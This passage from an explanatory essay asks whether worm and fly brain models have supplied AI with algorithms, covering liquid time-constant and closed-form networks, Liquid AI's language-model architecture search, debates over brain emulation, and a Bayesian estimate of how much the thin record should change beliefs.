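| x after one step | 0.225 / 1.125 = 0.2 | 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 |

Under the strong input, the neuron covers a third of the distance to its new level in one step. If the input becomes weak again once x has reached 0.8, x falls only to 0.733 in the next step, a ninth of the way back. The neuron therefore responds quickly to a strong signal and returns slowly after the signal weakens. In an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network, each neuron's time constant is the same whatever the input.

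Hasani and colleagues also prove that if f is bounded, the state stays within fixed limits no matter how large the input becomes. This is useful in a controller because a faulty sensor can't drive the neurons to extreme values.

Their own tests gave mixed results. They compared a liquid network with an LSTM and three continuous-time networks on seven datasets, with five runs each. The liquid network had the best average on four. Its error on traffic prediction was 0.099, against 0.169 for the LSTM, but its other three leads were small relative to the variation between runs. It came last of the five in recognising people's activities from sensor data (95.67%, against 97.26% for the best), and the LSTM beat it on handwritten digits. It did better in some further tests, including predicting the movements of a simulated running robot.

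The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses that matter for language. Liquid networks are not an obvious choice for learning connections between distant parts of a sequence, because the training signal fades as it passes back through earlier time steps. They also take more time and memory than simpler continuous-time networks, because a solver has to work through many small steps.

### The closed-form version

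If f stayed constant, nobody would need the small steps. In the example, the state under the strong input would follow

x(t) = 0.8 − 0.6 e^(−t/0.2)

This formula gives 0.436 after 0.1 seconds, so the 0.4 from the single step in the table was slightly too low. It also gives the value after a full second, 0.796, in one calculation instead of ten. In a real network, however, f changes with the input and the neurons' own states, so the formula no longer holds exactly.

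In 2022 Hasani, Lechner and others published an approximation called a closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC. Its usual form is

x(t) = σ(−f t) g + (1 − σ(−f t)) h

Here f, g and h are trained networks that read the input and the previous state. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the new state is a blend of g and h that changes with the time elapsed. If f is 2, the blend goes from half g and half h at t = 0 to 12% g and 88% h one second later.

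*Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that CfCs match the accuracy of liquid time-constant networks with much less computation. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) finds that they need about as much computation as an LSTM. So the approximation reduced the computation liquid networks need, but only to the level of the standard alternative.

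It also removed more of the biology. Trained networks replaced the leak and the fixed level A, which no longer appear as separate quantities, leaving a gate that depends on time and on the input. LSTMs have had input-dependent gates since 1997, so the new part is how the gate uses time. That should help most when measurements arrive at irregular intervals, as hospital readings often do.

Hasani, Lechner and their co-workers ran most of the well-known comparisons themselves. Other papers apply the networks to fairly small problems. The 2026 comparison with LSTMs covers pattern recognition and possible clinical uses, and *Towards Green AI-Native Networks* (2025) uses a neural circuit policy to estimate the energy use of mobile-phone base stations. Success on such tasks would show that the method is useful for sensor data, but not that it suits language models.

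### What Liquid AI's models contain

Hasani, Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023 as a spin-off from MIT. Its models are small enough to run on phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company chose the design of its second-generation models.

Liquid AI ran an automated search that assembled candidate networks from many kinds of building block, including CfCs, ordinary state-space models such as Mamba, and Liquid-S4, a state-space model with a liquid element. State-space models read a sequence while updating a running summary of it, mostly by linear rules. The company trained the candidates, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and measured speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor.

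The search repeatedly produced a simpler design with no CfCs or state-space blocks. Most of its layers are gated short convolutions, and the rest use attention, the transformer mechanism that lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw on all earlier ones. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten convolution layers and six attention layers. Adding state-space or similar blocks didn't improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or made them use more memory.

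A gated short convolution mixes each token with the two before it. Suppose one feature has the values 2, 1 and 3 for three successive tokens, and the layer computes input gates of 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying the values by the gates gives 2, 0 and 3, which removes the middle token's contribution. With trained weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.9, and an output gate of 0.5 reduces it to 0.95. The calculation has no differential equation or time constant, and the layer doesn't carry a state forward from one token to the next.

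This is the most informative comparison between liquid networks and state-space models, even though Liquid AI ran it on its own tests. The company had reason to favor its founders' invention, yet its search did not select it. The result applies only to language models on small devices, where short convolutions run especially fast, so it doesn't show that CfCs are worse for steering a car or reading a sensor.

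The 2026 models take the same approach. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes a larger model built on an LFM2 predecessor, with a bigger vocabulary, more training and large-scale reinforcement learning. For the next generation, the company ran the search again on 14 combinations of device and software. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the resulting network has 24 layers. Thirteen are gated short convolutions, six use full attention, and five use attention restricted to the most recent 256 tokens. The convolutions now span seven tokens instead of three. None of the layers is a liquid time-constant or closed-form layer.

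The models are competitive for their size. The company reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 scored 71.4 on a test of using software tools, compared with 62.8 for a Qwen model more than five times as large, but that it scored well below the Qwen model on difficult science questions (63.4 against 80.4). The models contain no liquid neurons, so their good scores are not evidence for liquid neurons.

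### How much of the worm is left

Liquid AI argues that there is still a connection. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* says that the company designed the models by "drawing from" liquid time-constant networks. In both, the input affects the calculation that the network applies to it: in a liquid neuron it changes the time constant, and in LFM2 it sets the gates. The company describes both as cases of a linear input-varying operator, which has the form

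y = T(x) x

where T(x) is a table of weights that the network computes from the input x. It also regards a short convolution as a simple dynamical system whose memory falls to zero after a fixed number of steps. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* accepts some continuity too, and describes LFM2 as a scaled-up "liquid-inspired" architecture.

Hasani has also argued more broadly for learning from biology, calling the principles of biological computation "a great resource for creating high-performance interpretable AI" in *new deep learning models*, ISTA's press release about the steering network. Later research gives him some support, since researchers are still finding new uses for liquid time-constant networks. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) combines attention with a gate derived from them.

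The company's category is too broad to support its argument. By its own account, input-varying operators include attention, so an ordinary transformer would owe as much to the worm as LFM2 does. Input-dependent gates are also much older than liquid networks. Liquid AI explains LFM2's reliance on short convolutions by citing the processors in phones and the software libraries written for them. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an outside description of one of the company's models, simply calls it a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network.

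The worm therefore supplied a starting idea for liquid neurons, which the company's language models have since dropped. Hasani and colleagues were modest about the biology from the beginning. In their 2020 paper, they describe liquid networks as "loosely inspired by biology" and trace the equation to general models of neurons that don't fire spikes. Their sources for the equation include one from 1907 and a 1996 model of the tap-withdrawal circuit.

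### Did any of this need a connectome or a simulation?

The early controllers ran part of the worm's connectome as a simulated circuit, but that part covered only 11 of the worm's 302 neurons. Biologists had described the touch circuit in 1985, the year before the complete map appeared, although the 1985 team included all four people who published that map. None of the later networks needed a full connectome. A designer could build the four-layer network from a sentence describing the order of the layers, and the liquid neuron came from equations for cells and synapses.

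No single version meets all four requirements for spillover. The tap-withdrawal controllers depended on worm wiring, but nobody extracted a principle from that wiring, and engineers didn't take up the work. The liquid neuron is easy to describe without mentioning a worm and has spread beyond neuroscience, but it didn't depend on a map or an emulation. Its results against good baselines are also mixed.

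It is harder to rule out that worm simulation influenced the researchers themselves. Hasani and Radu Grosu, who worked on the controllers and on liquid networks, also co-wrote the 2018 paper on OpenWorm's program c302 and had published another worm simulator, SIM-CE, the year before. They may have thought of liquid neurons because they had spent years writing equations for worm synapses. If so, worm simulation helped AI by training people who later built something else, which a project could do even if its simulated worm never worked.

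## How much small nervous systems tell us about larger brains

No case from the fly or the worm has met all four requirements for spillover. But people who worry that emulation research feeds AI are mostly thinking of larger brains, and a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. The limited evidence of spillover so far could mean that partial copies of brains are of little use to AI, or only that nobody has yet copied the right brain well enough.

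What small nervous systems can tell us about larger brains depends less on their size than on how well researchers have copied them and whether large brains use the same algorithms. In 2024, for example, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. Their model is much bigger than any fly model but contains much less information about how a brain's neurons connect.

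### Why the thin record may mean little

Fly and worm models may have contributed little to AI because the existing ones are poor, in which case nobody has yet seen what an accurate emulation would offer an AI developer. Anyone who makes this argument should state how good a model would have to be before its failure to help AI counted as evidence that emulation research doesn't feed AI.

One objection is that much of what flies and worms do is innate, so their wiring maps may reveal little about learning in general. On this view, the cortex would be more valuable to map.

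How far this excuse applies depends on which animals have the general learning algorithm. In a discussion of Byrnes's work, one reader suggested that a rat's intelligence is harder to build than what humans add to it, because a rat relies on hundreds or thousands of finely tuned survival behaviours. Byrnes disagreed about the cortex, because he thinks a column of human cortex does much the same calculation as a column of rat cortex, or the equivalent cells in a bird or lizard. If he is right, a mouse emulation would be a good guide to what AI developers might learn from a human one, while a fly emulation would be a poor guide to either.

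### Why it may mean more

Flies do learn, however, and researchers have completely mapped the wiring of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. If a wiring map could reveal a learning algorithm, one might expect this one to have done so. But the learning rule in the latest fly simulation came from experiments on living flies, as did the knowledge behind the hashing algorithm. So innate behaviour can't fully explain why fly and worm models have contributed so little to AI. The mushroom body is evidence that maps alone reveal little about learning. It is weaker evidence about what a working emulation would reveal, because no whole-brain fly model yet learns as a fly does.

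The worm's record is longer. Researchers first mapped its nervous system four decades ago, and *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, in Asterisk, reports more than 25 years of attempts to simulate it. An early review on GreaterWrong found the attempts so incomplete that its author guessed whole brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

The worm may not be the easiest case, though that guess assumes it is. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body bends into shapes no current algorithm can follow. Recordings of larval zebrafish cover 70–80% of their roughly 100,000 neurons, a larger share than in the worm, though they sample the neurons only about once a second. Few people have also worked seriously on emulating the worm in the forty years since its wiring was mapped. Schons counts about 125 names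 on OpenWorm's list of contributors after a decade, whereas the Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists.

AI laboratories also had good reason to use anything valuable in these maps, and at least one had early access. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes how the company's neuron-tracing software helped produce a map of 25,000 fly neurons in 2020. The same work produced TensorStore, a program for storing very large datasets. Machine-learning engineers now use TensorStore widely, so connectomics did contribute to AI, but the contribution was a software tool rather than an algorithm from the fly.

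Google's work on the fly map is better evidence than the forty years of worm research, because Google employed both the people who knew the data and the people who could have used it. But their access to the map doesn't mean anyone searched it for algorithms. The mapping team was trying to trace neurons accurately, and AI developers probably had little reason to look for ideas in a fly's brain because they were getting reliable gains from larger models.

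### Byrnes on worms and humans

In April 2023 a reader asked Byrnes how the record of worm brain models fit with his hopes for mapping human brains. Byrnes replied that, "as crazy as it sounds", emulating a human may in some ways be easier than emulating a worm, and pointed to his 2020 essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*.

The essay starts from the strange ways evolution solves problems. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit worked, but it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seemed to depend on stray electrical effects that an engineer would try to eliminate. Byrnes expects real evolution to have used neurons' side effects in the same way.

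Byrnes also cites the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters. Researchers know its wiring and have studied it for decades, yet they can't fully explain how it works. Its function is simple, though. It produces a rhythm that Byrnes says he could program in a single line of code.

He then applies the distinction to worms and humans. Any detail of a worm's neuron might be an accident, or it might help the worm in a situation that arises once every five generations, so a modeller can't tell which details to keep. Someone modelling human intelligence has a clearer target, such as holding a conversation or inventing new technology, and can leave out anything that doesn't contribute to it.

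One reader objected that Byrnes was applying different standards, asking only for the main algorithms in the human but for everything down to the molecules in the worm. The objection is fair, because a modest standard, such as crawling and finding food, gives the worm's modeller a clear target too, and a strict standard would make the human far harder to model. Byrnes conceded much of this in an added clarification, which says that it is feasible to explain how a nervous system produces particular behaviours, but not to explain every way it helps the animal survive.

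So his argument gives little reason to think anyone could copy a whole human before a whole worm. It better supports the idea that someone could extract the useful part of human intelligence without copying either, which is closer to what people worry about when they fear leaks.

Byrnes's later writing on uploading makes this clearer. In November 2023 he gave eight examples of why he doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding it. The worm is only one of them, and he admits that he doesn't know the details of that work. Several of the others come from mammals:

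- Neurons that control the release of milk fire in synchronised bursts. Researchers took decades to reproduce the bursts from the properties of the cells, although they knew exactly what they were trying to explain and could reach the cells easily.
- Animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours later. Two molecular changes that seem to make this possible last about three and eight hours, so recordings that cover only a few seconds would miss them.

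These difficulties would affect a mouse or human emulation at least as much as a worm emulation. They support Byrnes's view that useful algorithms would come before a complete copy of a brain.

In the discussion of his eight examples, Byrnes mentioned that Dalrymple, whose worm project ended early, was still hopeful about a crash programme to upload a human. Ken Hayworth, who works on brain scanning, once suggested that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate than the worm, because nobody knew whether many of the worm's synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. An OpenWorm developer disagreed because the worm had a complete map, a name for every cell and much cheaper experiments. Better data on the worm have since resolved only part of Hayworth's objection.

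Byrnes's crab example suggests another reason to discount the record from small animals. If small circuits do simple things, engineers will often have found ways to do them already, as they had with walking rhythms and steering by feedback. A cortex might do something engineers haven't managed, as Flourish hopes. But AI developers are already working without brain maps on Flourish's goals, continual learning and lower energy use, and a cortex's algorithms may already be familiar by the time anyone has copied one.

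### Small animals first

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Schons led, proposes perfecting emulation in small animals before applying the methods to larger brains. Researchers would start with an insect or a larval fish, mapping and recording the brains of 50 to 100 animals and switching neurons on and off to see what changes. Schons estimates that this could produce a well-validated emulation in three to eight years for $100 million or more.

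For larger brains, the plan depends on predicting how neurons behave from their structure, because nobody can record a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron. A machine-learning program would train on tissue for which researchers had both a detailed map and recordings of activity, then predict activity in other tissue from the map alone. Some evidence suggests this could work, since a 2021 study of mouse cortex by Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But Schons calls the approach speculative and unproven.

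Researchers could use a small animal, such as a fish, to test directly how much recording a mouse emulation would need. Once they had recordings of nearly all the fish's neurons, they could withhold some of those recordings when building the emulation and see how much worse it became. The result would apply to the mouse even if the two animals had no algorithm in common.

Some methods have proved easier to transfer between species than others. Slicing, imaging and tracing work in much the same way across species. Schons puts the cost of the first worm map at about $16,500 per neuron and that of recent maps of small animals at about $100 per neuron. Recording methods are harder to transfer because some species lack the genetic tools, won't tolerate being held still or have neurons too deep for a microscope to reach. Fitted values may not transfer either, as the models of the fly's compass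 showed.

Principles found in one species have sometimes applied to others too. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out their equations for the nerve impulse by studying squid, and modellers still use them for mammals. But The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that neuroscience has had no equivalent of the microchip, which made each later advance easier. Even major findings, such as the discovery that some neurons in the visual system respond to lines at particular angles, have not had that effect.

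If Schons's plan works, the fly's failure to supply AI with algorithms will be weak evidence about whether the mouse will supply any. The small animals would contribute a program that turns brain maps into running models. Someone could then apply that program to a piece of mouse cortex, and anything AI gained would come from the cortex rather than the fly.

### How far the record should change anyone's mind

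A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that larger partial emulations would leak algorithms to AI. Let *a* be the probability of seeing as little spillover as we have if that is true, and *b* the probability of seeing so little if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

0.5 × a / (0.5 × a + 0.5 × b)

If larger emulations wouldn't leak, small ones probably wouldn't have either, so let *b* be 0.95. Someone who starts out 50% confident that larger emulations would leak, but thinks flies and worms were never likely to yield much, might set *a* at 0.8. Their belief falls only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.475), or about 46%. Someone with the same starting belief who thinks a leak should have appeared by now might set *a* at 0.3, and their belief falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.475), or 24%. The table also covers other starting beliefs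 and a middle value of *a*.

| Starting belief | a = 0.8 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| 80% | 77% | 72% | 56% |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about flies and worms and still disagree about how much those facts matter, because they assign different values to *a*. Breaking *a* down makes it easier to estimate. Visible spillover from small-animal research by now requires that some model captured a brain well enough to expose its algorithms, that those algorithms include something AI developers lacked, and that someone noticed, used and disclosed it. If these conditions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, each assuming the ones before it, the chance of visible spillover is 0.2 and *a* is 0.8. For *a* to be about 0.3, all three probabilities would have to be around 0.9.

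Given the state of the models, 0.9 is hard to defend for the first of these, and even 0.5 may be too high. A value of *a* near 0.8 therefore seems more reasonable, and the thin record should only slightly lower anyone's belief that larger emulations would leak into AI. A clear success would change that belief much more. With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.95, the chance of a clear success is 0.2 if larger emulations would leak and 0.05 if they wouldn't, so seeing one would raise a belief of 50% to 80%.

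An accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish would lower *a* even if it gave AI nothing, because a poor copy could no longer explain the lack of benefit. The first probability would rise from 0.5 to 1. With the others unchanged, *a* would fall to 0.6, and the 50% belief would end at 39% instead of 46%.

The zebrafish may provide an earlier test. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva and imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the wiring map to be finished in 2026. Zebrafish have a cerebellum, which Byrnes counts among the brain's large learning systems. If the map and recordings revealed a learning rule that beat a matched baseline, it would be much harder to argue that AI researchers can learn something useful only from a cortex.

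Evidence from the cortex itself would be stronger. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and mapped the same tissue, at a cost of about $100 million. If years of work on these data produced no usable principle, that would be harder to dismiss than the same result in a fly. Byrnes would be less surprised than most by such a failure, since he doubts that cortical maps reveal much about learning. Flourish might keep a success secret, so its silence would be only weak evidence of failure. But a published algorithm that beat a well-tuned conventional network would be strong evidence that research on larger brains can feed AI in a way that research on smaller ones hasn't.
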